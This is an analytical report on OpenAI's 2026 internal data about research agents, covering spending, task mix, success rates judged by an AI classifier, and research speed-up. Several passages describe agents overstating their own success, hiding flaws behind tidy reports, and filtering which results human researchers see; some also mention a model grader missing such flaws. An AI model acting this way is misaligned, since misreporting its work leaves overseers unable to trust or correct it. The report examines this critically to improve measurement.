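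Researchers may also have started running more agents at once, with or without a new model. The agents' running time more than tripled over the summer relative to people's working time, roughly matching the rise in the median bill. This suggests that more expensive tokens were not the only cause of the rise. But the similarity is weak evidence, because running time is a total and the bill is a median, and the two can change for different reasons.

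Finally, a change in measurement could explain part of the jump. OpenAI's data miss some agent use because researchers' tools change quickly. If the company began to count a popular tool in July, recorded spending would rise even if nobody had changed how they worked.

Separate monthly figures for tokens, prices and models would largely explain why spending rose. If higher token prices were the cause, spending would have risen much faster than the number of tokens. If access to Astra was the cause, Astra's share of the tokens would have jumped when spending did, probably for many people within a few days. A breakdown by team would also help, because the rewriting of training code should have affected reinforcement learning teams most.

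### Growth in tokens, and other teams at OpenAI

Token counts don't depend on prices, and OpenAI had published some in June. *How agents are transforming work* (2026) compares departments by their median active user's output tokens, which are the tokens the models write. Between November 2025 and June 2026, this measure rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. In September the company said researchers' use was still growing faster than other teams'.

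The 56-fold increase came before the steep climb in the dollar figures, so Astra cannot have caused it. Part of it probably came from OpenAI's staff moving from chatbots to agents during those months, since the counts combine Codex with ChatGPT. A chatbot asked why a program fails gives one answer, while an agent may write dozens of commands and several versions of the code before it replies, so output tokens can multiply even when people ask for help no more often.

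The multiples also don't show which department uses agents most. The average engineer at OpenAI had already moved most of their use to Codex by December 2025, so engineering probably started from a higher level in November. A department that grew 27-fold from a high level can still use agents much more than one that grew 32-fold from a low level. The comparison does show that rapid growth was not limited to research, which weakens any explanation that relies only on how AI researchers work.

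### Why the API price is neither a cost nor a measure of work

The sums that Udinmwen's article calls "compute bills" are customer prices, not OpenAI's costs. If those prices include a large profit margin, OpenAI could be spending far less than $600 a day on chips and electricity.

The true cost also depends on what the chips would otherwise be used for. At night, when customers need fewer of them, an extra hour of agent use may cost OpenAI little more than the electricity. When every chip is busy, the same hour displaces a paying customer or someone's experiment, so the true cost may be close to the API price or above it.

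The spending figures also depend on how OpenAI priced repeated input. API customers usually pay a lower rate for text that the system has already processed and stored. Suppose a job uses 10 million input tokens, 90 per cent of them stored, at made-up prices of $4 per million for new tokens and $0.40 per million for stored ones. The input costs $7.60 with the discount and $40 without it. OpenAI did not say whether its figures include the discount.

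New models create a similar problem. Astra had no public price in mid-August, so if researchers were using it, OpenAI must have assigned it one. A higher price per token makes a job more expensive even if the agent does the same work. A better model may also need fewer attempts, which lowers spending while the researcher gets more done.

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or around 13-fold a year, over the past three years, according to research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson that Stewart (2026) summarises in *The Epoch Brief*. At that rate, $600 a day would buy nearly twice as much of the same performance after three months. But OpenAI's researchers can use the newest model without a limit, so they have little reason to save money by using an older one, and the newest model is seldom the cheapest. The 13-fold estimate is therefore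 a better guide to what last year's abilities cost now than to how far OpenAI's bill will fall.

### The sums over a year

Over a year of 250 workdays, $600 a day comes to $150,000 and $7,000 a day to $1.75 million. If OpenAI's daily figures are averages that include weekends, the annual totals are $219,000 and about $2.6 million. These are annual rates, not amounts that anybody had spent, because the median researcher still used almost nothing in February.

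If a researcher costs the company $400,000 a year, a round number chosen for illustration, the median agent use adds 37.5 per cent to that cost at API prices. Assuming the researcher's work is worth what the company pays for it, agents have to raise its value by the same percentage to break even. The heavy user's agents add $1.75 million a year, so that person would have to become more than five times as productive.

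The unfavorable second result depends almost entirely on the API price. If running the models cost OpenAI a quarter of that price, the heavy user's agents would cost $437,500 and would pay for themselves if they roughly doubled the researcher's output. A good researcher may also be worth far more to the company than their salary. OpenAI allows this much use, which suggests that it considers the agents worthwhile overall, but doesn't show that each researcher's use pays for itself.

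### The gap between typical and heavy users

The 90th-percentile user consumed nearly twelve times as much as the median user. Some of that gap must come from differences between jobs, because OpenAI defines a researcher broadly. A project manager may use an agent to summarise results, while an engineer who tests infrastructure can run a dozen agents all day.

Skill may also matter. Someone who can divide a problem into clear, independent parts can hand more work to agents and spend less time sorting out the results. In METR's small sample of its own staff, the person with the most active agents also had one of the largest estimated time savings. If OpenAI's heavy users are mostly people like that, the gap in spending is a rough indication of how much the median researcher could gain by learning from them.

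But high use can also be a sign of waste. A researcher who gives an agent a vague task and restarts it six times will use more tokens than a colleague who explained it properly the first time. With no limit on use, researchers have little pressure to notice the waste. To tell skill from waste, OpenAI would have to compare people who do similar jobs and check how much of their agents' work they kept.

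Timing may explain part of the gap. If OpenAI ranked researchers separately each day, the person at the 90th percentile on Monday may have run one very large job and used little for the rest of the week. In that case, the annual figure of $1.75 million would not match any researcher's actual spending. If OpenAI ranked researchers by their average over several weeks, the figure would describe a stable group of very heavy users. OpenAI did not specify the period in its post.

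### Whether large internal budgets compound a laboratory's lead

Mink argues in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that spending on this scale points to a competitive advantage for the leading laboratories. They can use a new model before anyone else, which gives them time to learn how to work with it, and they can afford to run it throughout the working day. If that work improves the next model, their researchers again get a better tool first, and the advantage could compound.

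The budget part of the argument is plausible. A university group of ten people who matched OpenAI's median use would pay $1.5 million a year at API prices, more than many such groups could afford. OpenAI can manage the expense. With 1,000 researchers, the minimum average of $940 a day each comes to $235 million over 250 workdays, about 0.6 per cent of the $40 billion in annualised revenue that Epoch AI attributes to the company. The true average may be several times the minimum, but OpenAI pays its own costs rather than the API price.

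If Willison is right about late July, OpenAI's researchers had a head start of only about six weeks with Astra before 3 September, when the company announced it and began offering it to selected organisations. Mink thinks the advantage may outlast exclusive access, because people who already know how to assign tasks and preserve useful context will be ahead of those who are just starting. But rivals such as Anthropic also use their own models before release, so early access gives the leading laboratories a clearer advantage over everyone else than over one another.

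Whether the advantage compounds depends on how much each model helps to build the next. If five successive models each make research 20 per cent faster, it ends up about 2.5 times as fast as at the start. If the first model adds 20 per cent but each later one adds half as much as the one before, research ends up about 1.4 times as fast, and a competitor has a good chance of catching up. OpenAI's figures do not show which case applies. As Mink points out, they include no comparison with rivals and no rate of compounding.

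A laboratory that uses its strongest models internally also has to control them. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used for the inference it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. Its August restrictions on Astra suggest that researchers may also have the least freedom to use the model that could help them most.

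## Which research tasks the agents are given

To see what kind of work its researchers' agents were doing, OpenAI sorted the text they wrote into categories of AI research work. It took the categories from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks. Agents' output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of it. OpenAI says that agents do the work while people make the decisions, but counting tokens is a poor way to check this.

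### How Epoch AI divided up the work

The list was modeled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations and the tasks and skills each requires. Economists use it to estimate which jobs AI might affect. Its closest match to a researcher at an AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

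Without a better list of research tasks, people who forecast the automation of AI research tend to extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or benchmark scores. An earlier Epoch study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, observed that research groups had begun building tests of AI's research skills piecemeal, using tasks that intuitively seemed relevant. A full list lets forecasters see which parts of the job a rising score covers.

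Epoch AI compiled its list by reviewing earlier literature and brainstorming, then grouped the tasks into six phases. The table illustrates each phase with the training-schedule experiment described at the start.

| Phase | What it covers | Example from the training-schedule experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing whether the new schedule deserves a test on a larger model |
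| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Working out what a fair comparison with the standard recipe requires |
| Build | Code and datasets | Editing the code that sets the size of the adjustments |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Restarting the run after the chips run out of memory |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, work from outside the company | Checking whether the gap between the two results could be chance |
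| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing the report that compares the two results |

Epoch's researchers divided the phases further. "Run", for example, consists of monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service that customers use stable. When the researchers were unsure whether to split a task, they asked whether AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They divided tasks that call for "taste", such as judging whether to scale up a training recipe, especially finely because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. They also considered organising the list by stage of model development, but then tasks such as writing experiment code would have appeared several times.

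The list is a first attempt, and Epoch AI presents it as its authors' view rather than the whole organisation's. It describes how people do AI research today. Future systems might work differently. For example, they might not need a memo summarising the main results if they can share those results another way.

Epoch also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (not used) to 5 (little or no human involvement). At level 3, the AI does large parts of the task under the close direction of a person, who makes the choices and puts the parts together. At level 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. OpenAI's definition of a research intern could fit either level.

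Epoch had suggested using its list to classify companies' internal records of AI use, and OpenAI did so within three months, but it reported tokens rather than automation ratings. High token use for monitoring could come from agents that look after runs all night or from agents that answer researchers' questions about those runs, and only the first kind would come near level 4.

### What the agents wrote between January and August

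In January the largest category was research and infrastructure code, meaning the programs for experiments and the software that supports them. Agents wrote more of it as the year went on. OpenAI also highlights growth in technical help and in monitoring runs.

Growth in every category was almost inevitable because researchers' total use of tokens was rising steeply. If the total grows tenfold, even a category whose share falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent doubles in size. The mix of tasks therefore matters more than the growth, and OpenAI says that the mix is changing, with researchers increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

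That is compatible with the tiny share for planning if "higher-level" refers to the size of the request. In January a researcher might have asked for a function that sets the size of the adjustments, and in August might have asked for the whole comparison of two training schedules. The second request is higher-level, but the researcher has still decided what to compare.

*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reproduces the chart and captions it as showing an increase in all categories of "research activity", which is close to OpenAI's own wording. But OpenAI counted only the tokens agents wrote, so the chart can't show whether the company as a whole did more of each activity. If researchers used to watch their own training runs and now have agents do it, the tokens for monitoring rise even though the company monitors the same number of runs.

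The growth in monitoring is still informative. Epoch's definition of the task includes catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back on course. The task suits agents well because long runs continue through the night and someone has to notice when they fail. In November Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference. Failed attempts also produce tokens, so a large volume of code is weak evidence that agents are good at writing it.

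Output tokens also understate work that consists mostly of reading. An agent might read 50,000 tokens of logs, find nothing wrong and write one sentence, while an agent that writes a data-processing program may produce thousands of tokens after reading very little. Monitoring and analysis would probably make up a larger share of the total if it were measured by tokens read or by running time.

The mix of tasks can change even if no individual researcher delegates anything new. If infrastructure engineers adopted agents first and project managers followed in the spring, the share of code would fall because the group of users had changed. Counting tokens also gives heavy users much more weight, so the breakdown may mainly describe what they ask for.

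Small categories need particular caution. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's post, the charts of success rates are based on a random 2 per cent of conversations. If OpenAI sampled the same way for the breakdown by task, 100,000 conversations would yield a sample of 2,000. If one conversation in a thousand concerned high-level planning, the sample would contain about two of them, too few to show whether planning was growing, though the sample would still show that planning was rare.

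### Whether the agents make decisions

Making a decision takes far fewer words than carrying it out. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare 20 training schedules. The agent writes 30,000 tokens of code and starts the runs. After a few hours, it stops 15 of them and explains in 60 tokens that their early results look poor. The explanation is 0.2 per cent of what the agent wrote, but the decision ended three quarters of the experiment. If one of the 15 would have overtaken the others later, as slow-starting schedules sometimes do, the researcher may never find out.

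OpenAI's method of classification could leave the decision out of the count. If OpenAI assigned each session to a single category, this one would count as code or as running experiments. If it classified smaller pieces of text, the 60 tokens might count as a decision, as monitoring, or as communication, since the sixth phase includes communicating decisions. The count also depends on whether OpenAI included the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If an agent weighed the 15 runs at length before stopping them, the decision would take up much more than 60 tokens.

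An agent can also influence a decision that a person makes. Suppose the agent lets all 20 runs finish and reports the three best, and the researcher picks one of them for a test on a larger model. The agent has chosen the candidates, and the runs it left out might show that the chosen schedule crashed twice before it succeeded, a warning that it could be unstable on a large model. OpenAI's statement that people judge which ideas and results to pursue can be true even if agents determine which results those people see.

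Monitoring involves similar choices. An agent restoring a failing run has to judge whether a sudden rise in errors is harmless, whether to go back to an earlier saved version, and which setting to change. A person might have made dozens of these choices during a long run. Because monitoring grew notably, agents have probably taken over more of them, even though little of their output counts as planning.

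This evidence doesn't prove that agents direct OpenAI's research. People also plan in few words, and if researchers made every important choice themselves, planning would still be a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's description of the human role is plausible, especially for large decisions such as which ideas go into a core training run. Pachocki was still designing complex systems himself in the spring. The breakdown shows that researchers seldom ask agents to write long research plans, but not how many choices agents make while carrying out other people's plans.

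Counting decisions would be more informative than counting tokens. OpenAI could take a sample of completed experiments and record every decision to start, stop, change or drop something. For each one, it could note whether the agent acted alone, recommended an option or only carried out an instruction. It could also report how often researchers reject an agent's recommendation. If they accept 99 in 100, either the agent has excellent judgement or the researchers have stopped checking. Carefully reviewing a few past decisions could show which.

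### Why researchers ask their colleagues for less help

Other evidence supports the reported growth in technical help. OpenAI says colleagues find agents excellent at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments noticed attendance falling in 2026, and one stopped its sessions to spend the time on other improvements to its systems.

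OpenAI also charted a fall in the number of new posts per day in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. Daily News' *OpenAI Researchers Consume Up to $7,000 Daily in AI Coding Tokens*, an unsigned summary, puts the fall at more than half since January and attributes it to the agents. OpenAI says only that the decline fits the broader shift towards agents.

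The simplest explanation is that researchers now ask an agent first. An agent can read the error message and the relevant code, try a repair and test it before a colleague would have replied. Researchers at OpenAI were also running a record number of experiments each in August. More experiments should cause more problems, so the fall in requests is more striking than it would be if they had been running fewer.

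Other changes could have caused some of the decline. OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed support channel that took over the traffic, but researchers may have moved their questions to private messages or team chats. The infrastructure may also have become more reliable or better documented. The chart counts only top-level posts, and the number of replies to each post varies widely, so the workload of human support staff may have fallen less than the number of posts did, especially if the remaining questions are the hardest ones.

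Some of the help that agents give may come from people, whose contribution is less visible. Johnston and colleagues report that 26.6 per cent of Codex users use "skills", a feature for sharing instructions for complex workflows. If an infrastructure team writes down the solution to a common problem as a skill, every researcher's agent can apply it, and nobody needs to post the question again. The agent and the team should then share the credit, because the agent applied a solution that the team found.

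The restrictions that followed the security incident in July make the last weeks of the period harder to interpret. Researchers had to adapt their work to them, which should have led to more questions, while the pause in some training should have led to fewer. These events can't have caused a decline that was already steady in the spring, so the earlier months are better evidence of what agents changed.

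OpenAI could test this explanation by comparing researchers who adopted agents early with those who adopted them late. If agents caused the decline, early adopters should have stopped posting first. The decline should also be steeper for problems that agents can reproduce and test, such as a crash with a clear error message, than for requests that need a person's permission.

Fewer questions also have a drawback, because the infrastructure team learns what is broken from its support channel. If 30 agents each work around a memory error that researchers would have reported, the fault remains, and some of the agents may have changed the experiment in the process.

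## Whether agents complete tasks that take days

OpenAI defines a research intern by the tasks a system can carry out, so the most relevant evidence is how often its agents succeed. In the September post, OpenAI suggests that success rates could be more informative about research progress than counts of code, but says they are complex to develop and validate. It published two charts of success rates, both based on its researchers' agent sessions from January to July 2026.

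### How OpenAI measured success

Researchers' requests come with no set of correct answers to check against, so OpenAI judged the sessions with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts sessions into categories. Such an agent can take several steps before it decides, such as opening a file or searching a log. The charts depend on three judgements about each session: whether the agent did what the researcher asked, how long a person would have needed for the task, and whether anyone intervened. OpenAI uses the estimated length as a stand-in for difficulty.

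The success rates cover only tasks with what OpenAI calls a "ground truth outcome", meaning a fact that settles whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If a researcher asks an agent to repair a crashing program and the program then runs, the outcome is fairly clear. But an agent asked why a model learns slowly may give a convincing explanation that nobody ever tests.

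In the chart of success over time, OpenAI also dropped any point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 different users. The minimum number of users prevents a few enthusiasts from determining the result. Still, a success rate of 40 per cent from 50 sessions has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points. OpenAI sampled 2 per cent of conversations, so a point with 50 sessions represents roughly 2,500 conversations. Rare kinds of task, probably including the longest ones, could easily have fewer conversations than that in a single month.

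The other chart shows success and interventions by task length. In the LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's post, a reader asked why this chart's numbers did not match the first chart's, and was told that it averages results from January through July. According to the caption, the chart excludes uncertain outcomes, but no minimum number of sessions is given. The values for the longest tasks, which matter most to the definition, may therefore be based on few cases.

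### How often agents succeeded, and with how much help

OpenAI reports that success rates "generally increased" across several task lengths between January and July. But over the last six months of the period, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

Press accounts give approximate values for the share without intervention, taken from the chart that averages the whole period: 86 per cent for tasks under 15 minutes, 43 per cent for four to eight hours, about 40 per cent for eight to 16 hours, and about 20 per cent above 32 hours. A task of three workdays, or 24 hours, falls between the last two ranges.

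EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises newer figures from OpenAI's November report. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without intervention rose from 23 to 46 per cent. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so these figures do not continue the September charts. They do have a clear denominator, which is the delegated tasks that OpenAI assessed.

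### 43 per cent of what?

The 43 per cent figure for tasks of four to eight hours could mean that agents completed 43 of every 100 tasks without help. It could also mean that 43 of every 100 successful tasks needed no help, in which case the number completed without help depends on the overall success rate. The table shows both readings for 100 tasks. OpenAI's written account gives no overall success rate for tasks of this length, so the table uses two assumed rates, 60 and 30 per cent.

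| Outcome of 100 tasks | 43% of all tasks | 43% of successes, if 60 tasks succeed | 43% of successes, if 30 tasks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without intervention | 43 | 26 | 13 |
| Success with intervention | At least 44 | 34 | 17 |
| Failure | At most 13 | 40 | 70 |

OpenAI said that more than half of the successes involved an intervention, so if 43 tasks in 100 succeeded without help, at least 44 succeeded with it. Agents would then have failed at no more than 13 tasks in 100. That would be a remarkable record for a period that began in January, when the median researcher hardly used agents.

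The later figures also count against reading 43 per cent as a success rate. Unaided success at this length was 13 per cent in March and only 35 per cent in October, so an average of 43 per cent between January and July is hard to believe unless the new method is far stricter than the old one. The 43 per cent is almost certainly a share of successful tasks, since the remaining 57 per cent would then match the "over half" that OpenAI describes. Quoting it as a success rate makes the agents look much better than they were.

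The 75 per cent failure rate for inference coding that Udinmwen reported in November rests on the opposite mistake. The underlying figure, according to EconoTimes, is the 25 per cent of these tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The other 75 per cent includes tasks that an agent finished after a researcher corrected it, which OpenAI's definition of an intern would count as successes.

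### The figure from DevDay

At DevDay, Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company's models finish over a third of day-long research tasks unaided. Constantin's report of the keynote doesn't name a test behind the figure or say how long a "day" is.

The closest match is October's 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. If the figure had risen steadily from 13 per cent in March, it would have reached about 32 per cent, just under a third, by September, but the actual rise may not have been steady. Patwardhan may well have been using an early version of the November results.

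She may also have taken the figure from the September chart, where about 40 per cent of tasks of eight to 16 hours involved no intervention. If that is a share of successful tasks only, as the 43 per cent appears to be, her claim is too strong. If agents succeeded at half of all such tasks, for example, they would have completed only 20 of every 100 without intervention.

Either way, her statement probably draws on the same kind of internal data as the charts, so it should not count as separate confirmation. It is also about one-day tasks, and an agent that completes a third of those without help will probably complete a smaller share of three-day tasks.

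### Researchers choose what to delegate

All of these rates are for tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent. People quickly learn what agents are bad at and do that work themselves, so the rates are almost certainly higher than they would be for randomly chosen research tasks of the same length. This matters less for the definition, because an intern's supervisor also chooses suitable work, but it would be wrong to infer that agents could do 35 per cent of all day-long research tasks at OpenAI.

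Researchers' choices about what to delegate have a less predictable effect on the trend. Successes can increase without any change in the agents if researchers get better at choosing tasks, and failures can increase despite better agents if researchers choose more ambitious ones. The Rundown AI points out that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise since March.

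This effect could be large because success rates differ widely between kinds of task. OpenAI estimates that between 1 August and 18 October agents needed no intervention to complete 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, compared with 25 per cent for inference code. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and monitoring made up a fifth of the total, the combined success rate would be about 36 per cent. If monitoring grew to half, the rate would rise to 52 per cent without any improvement in the agents at either kind of task. Monitoring was among the categories that grew most at OpenAI in 2026, so part of the reported progress may have come from a change in the mix of tasks.

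### What the uncertain cases could hide

Excluding uncertain outcomes probably raises the success rates too. Suppose the classifier labels 36 of 100 sessions as successes, 24 as failures and 40 as uncertain. The published rate would be 60 per cent, or 36 out of the 60 sessions not labelled uncertain. The true rate could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if every uncertain session failed, to 76 per cent, if every one succeeded.

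Some uncertain sessions must be successes, because a researcher who gets a useful answer may just close the window. But failures have more ways to end without a clear result, since the researcher may also lose patience and do the job alone, or start again with a different agent. Questions without a checkable answer are also likely to be harder for agents, which cannot test and correct their work on them. The number of excluded sessions at each length would show how much the result depends on them.

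### An AI grades the work of an AI

A classifier that makes mistakes at random will make agents look worse at easy tasks and better at hard ones, so it will overstate their success on tasks that take days. Suppose it misjudges one in ten successes and one in ten failures. If agents succeed at 90 of 100 short tasks, it will count 82 successes, of which 81 are real and one is a misjudged failure. If they succeed at 20 of 100 long tasks, it will count 26, of which 18 are real and eight are misjudged failures.

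The errors are unlikely to be random, however. An agent that halves the number of examples per adjustment to stop a crash, as in the case described at the start, leaves a finished run and a tidy report. A classifier that relies on the report will count a success, and if it is built on a similar model, it may miss the flaw for the same reason the agent did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) answers "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise" in its subtitle, and a classifier that relies on agents' accounts of their own work would count such claims as successes.

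An agentic classifier is more likely to avoid this bias than a model that only reads the transcript, because it can look for independent evidence, such as whether the researcher later used the code or whether the experiment ran with the intended settings. Researchers could also judge a sample of their own sessions, and OpenAI could publish how often the classifier agreed with them. Until then, the bias probably raises the success rates by an unknown amount.

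### Estimated task lengths

Because most tasks are short, a few errors in estimating their length can seriously distort the success rate for the longest ones. Suppose researchers delegate 1,000 one-hour tasks and 20 three-day tasks, and 1 per cent of the one-hour tasks are wrongly estimated to take three days. The three-day group then contains 30 tasks, ten of which take only an hour. If agents succeed at 80 per cent of the one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of the real three-day tasks, the group's success rate is 40 per cent, double the true rate for three-day tasks.

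The intervention figures may reflect such mixing. If the need for help built up steadily with the length of a task, doubling the length would square the share of successes without intervention. The 43 per cent at four to eight hours would fall to about 18 per cent at eight to 16 hours, but the press accounts put it at about 40 per cent. Some of the supposedly longer tasks may have been shorter. Researchers may also leave agents alone for longer on big jobs, or the long tasks at which agents succeed may be mostly repetitive, like running the same experiment with fifty settings.

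The estimate also depends on who is assumed to be doing the task. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis that also uses completion times estimated by a language model, assumes a median AI researcher working without AI help. It notes that people with AI help would finish sooner, so the same tasks would count as shorter. If OpenAI's estimates assume an unaided person, its researchers may be able to finish a "three-day task" in one day with the tools they now have.

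For some work, the time a task takes is a poor guide to its difficulty. A person who watches a training run for eight hours may spend most of that time waiting, while eight hours of work on a new algorithm may require many hard choices. An agent that can monitor the run may not be able to develop the algorithm.

### What the counts may understate

Counting sessions can make agents look worse than they are. If a researcher stops an agent five times because the request was badly worded, and the sixth attempt works, the classifier may record five failures and one success, a success rate of 17 per cent, even though the researcher got the task done. Researchers may also split a three-day job into six half-day sessions, and the agents' work is then counted only among the shorter tasks.

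Interventions are equally hard to interpret. A researcher who steps in only because they changed their mind about what to test makes the agent look less independent than it is. Repairs made after the session don't count as interventions, so an agent looks more independent than it is if the researcher says nothing while it works and then spends the next morning fixing the result. Counting any number of interventions as "one or more" also puts a single short hint in the same group as a dozen corrections.

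The success rates for long tasks are probably too high. Errors in estimated length, classifier errors and the omission of uncertain cases all raise them, and only the way sessions are counted clearly lowers them.

### Applying the definition

Since OpenAI's definition permits interventions and sets no success rate, the most lenient standard requires only that agents completed some real tasks of a few days, with whatever help they needed. The chart values make this very likely. If about 20 per cent of the successful tasks above 32 hours involved no intervention, agents completed some tasks of more than four workdays, including a few without help. The standard would still be met if many of those cases were misclassified. But it is so lenient that OpenAI probably met it well before September, since the sessions in the charts end in July.

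A middling standard would require agents to produce usable results on most well-defined tasks that take a few days, with a moderate number of corrections. By October they probably met this standard on tasks of four to eight hours. They completed 35 per cent of those without help, so their overall success rate was at least 50 per cent if unaided successes made up no more than 70 per cent of all successes. In the first half of the year, unaided successes made up less than half. This estimate is rough because it combines two methods, and it does not cover three-day tasks. The claim is plausible by this standard, but to establish it OpenAI would have to publish the overall success rate for three-day tasks, the number of sessions behind that rate and the typical number of interventions.

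Some readers will have applied a stricter standard, that agents complete most tasks of a few days without any intervention. The press encouraged this. *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, described the intern as completing tasks of several days "independently" under human direction. OpenAI's definition does not contain the word "independently". The agents clearly fell short of the stricter standard. In October they still failed at or needed help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly two thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. The likely errors in these figures mostly favour the agents, so better measurement would probably not change this conclusion.

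| Standard for tasks of a few days | Verdict on OpenAI's evidence |
|---|---|
| Lenient: agents complete some of them, with any amount of help | Very likely met, probably before September |
| Middling: agents complete most of them, with moderate help | Plausible, but shown at best for tasks of up to a day |
| Strict: agents complete most of them without help | Not met |

The middle standard comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "intern". Supervisors don't expect a human intern to work for three days without asking a question or needing a correction, but they would stop assigning such tasks to an intern who rarely finished them. The strict standard is closer to describing the automated researcher that OpenAI plans for 2028.

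An agent can be worth using even if it falls well below the middling standard, though. Suppose a task would take a researcher 24 hours, and describing it to an agent, correcting the agent and checking the result takes four. If the agent fails, the researcher still has to do the whole task. Delegating saves time on average if the agent succeeds more than one time in six, since four hours is a sixth of 24. For a half-hour task that takes 15 minutes to describe and check, the agent has to succeed more than half the time. A researcher can therefore reasonably give agents long tasks that they usually fail, provided that four hours is enough to recognise the failures. If the researcher misses a wrong result and builds the next month's experiments on it, the time lost can be far greater than the 20 hours that a success would have saved.

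## Whether OpenAI's research went faster

OpenAI's September post contains no direct measure of the result that matters, which is whether the company gets better models sooner than it would have without agents. Agents can save researchers time on individual tasks without making the company's research much faster overall. Agent hours and tokens only show how much went into the research, and researchers can write more code and run more experiments without learning more.

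In November, OpenAI listed lines of code and experiments as "outputs", alongside OpenAI ECI, an index of its models' capabilities. Of the three, only the index measures results in this sense. A team that runs twice as many experiments but takes just as long to find the same improvement has not sped up.

### More code and more experiments

OpenAI reported in September that the number of experiments per active experimenter had risen through 2026 and that August was the highest month since tracking began in January 2025. It also wrote that researchers were contributing code faster, but did not say in the text how many times faster.

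Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, read a chart in the November report as showing that lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but gave no starting date. On the same reading, agent use had grown about tenfold since July, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

Averages per active person can mislead because the group of active people changes. If 100 people each run ten experiments a month, and agents make experiments easy enough for 50 newcomers to run four each, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,200 but the average falls from ten to eight. The average can also rise because occasional experimenters stop. Publishing the totals as well would remove this doubt.

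Experiments increased along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI acknowledges that its available computing power has also grown significantly since 2025. This growth is the main reason for caution about the August record. A team with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments of the same size without any help from agents. The count also depends on how researchers divide their work, since ten small runs add more to it than one large one. Some of the summer's runs only tested new security restrictions. The number of experiments per chip, broken down by size, would be much easier to interpret.

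If Grendel1209 read the charts correctly, the gap between code and experiments has three plausible explanations. Agents may now write experiment code faster than the available chips can run it. Researchers may be running larger experiments, which would be compatible with faster progress. Or much of the new code may have little to do with experiments. Grendel1209 takes the gap as a reason to doubt that AI is speeding up research as much as some estimates for Anthropic imply. That is reasonable, but the gap is weak evidence because any of the three explanations could be right.

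Lines of code are a poor measure of output because agents may need more of them to do the same thing. Epoch AI used a better measure for OpenAI's public Codex repository, which holds the agent's own code. It had AI models estimate how long each accepted change would take an engineer without AI, as METR had done for its own staff's sessions. On a small but growing share of the days on which people contributed, the estimate came to more than 24 hours of work. This is good evidence that some engineers now produce far more in a day than they could without AI. Like METR's figures, the estimates probably overstate the gain in productivity, and they cover product engineering rather than research.

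### How bottlenecks limit the gain

If researchers spend 60 per cent of their time coding and running experiments, and 40 per cent deciding what to try, interpreting results and talking to colleagues, a 100-hour project includes 60 hours of coding and experiments. Agents that made this part three times as fast would cut it to 20 hours. The whole project would then take 60 hours, making it 1.67 times as fast. Even if coding and experiments took no time, the other 40 hours would limit the speed-up to 2.5 times.

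Further speedups in coding then save less and less time. Doubling the coding speed again would save ten hours. The researchers could save as much by cutting a quarter of the hours from the rest of the project, which now takes up two thirds of their time.

The example is based on the optimistic assumption that agents can make experiments, as well as coding, three times as fast. Agents can prepare a run sooner and restart it if it crashes at night, but a run that needs ten hours on the chips still takes ten hours.

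In another respect, the example understates the possible speedup, because it assumes that every project needs code and thinking in the same proportions as before. When code takes less time to write, researchers may test five versions of an idea instead of arguing about which one to test. They then use more code and less deliberation for each result, and their work can become more than 1.67 times as fast.

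### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, dealt with this problem in a July 2026 note called *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa wanted to know how much faster the researchers would have to work at everything they do to get the same benefit, a factor he calls researcher uplift.

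His simplest model multiplies the two kinds of work together:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the middle of the answers he gets when he asks people, and assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work. If code output rises by a factor of M, researcher uplift is M^β. For eight times the code, that is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

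The answer could depend on whether code and other work are complements, where more of one is of little use without more of the other, or substitutes, where more of one can make up for less of the other. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general formula that includes the elasticity of substitution, a number that describes how easily one kind of work can replace the other. The table shows what each assumption implies if code output has risen eightfold.

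| Relation between code and other work | Elasticity | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
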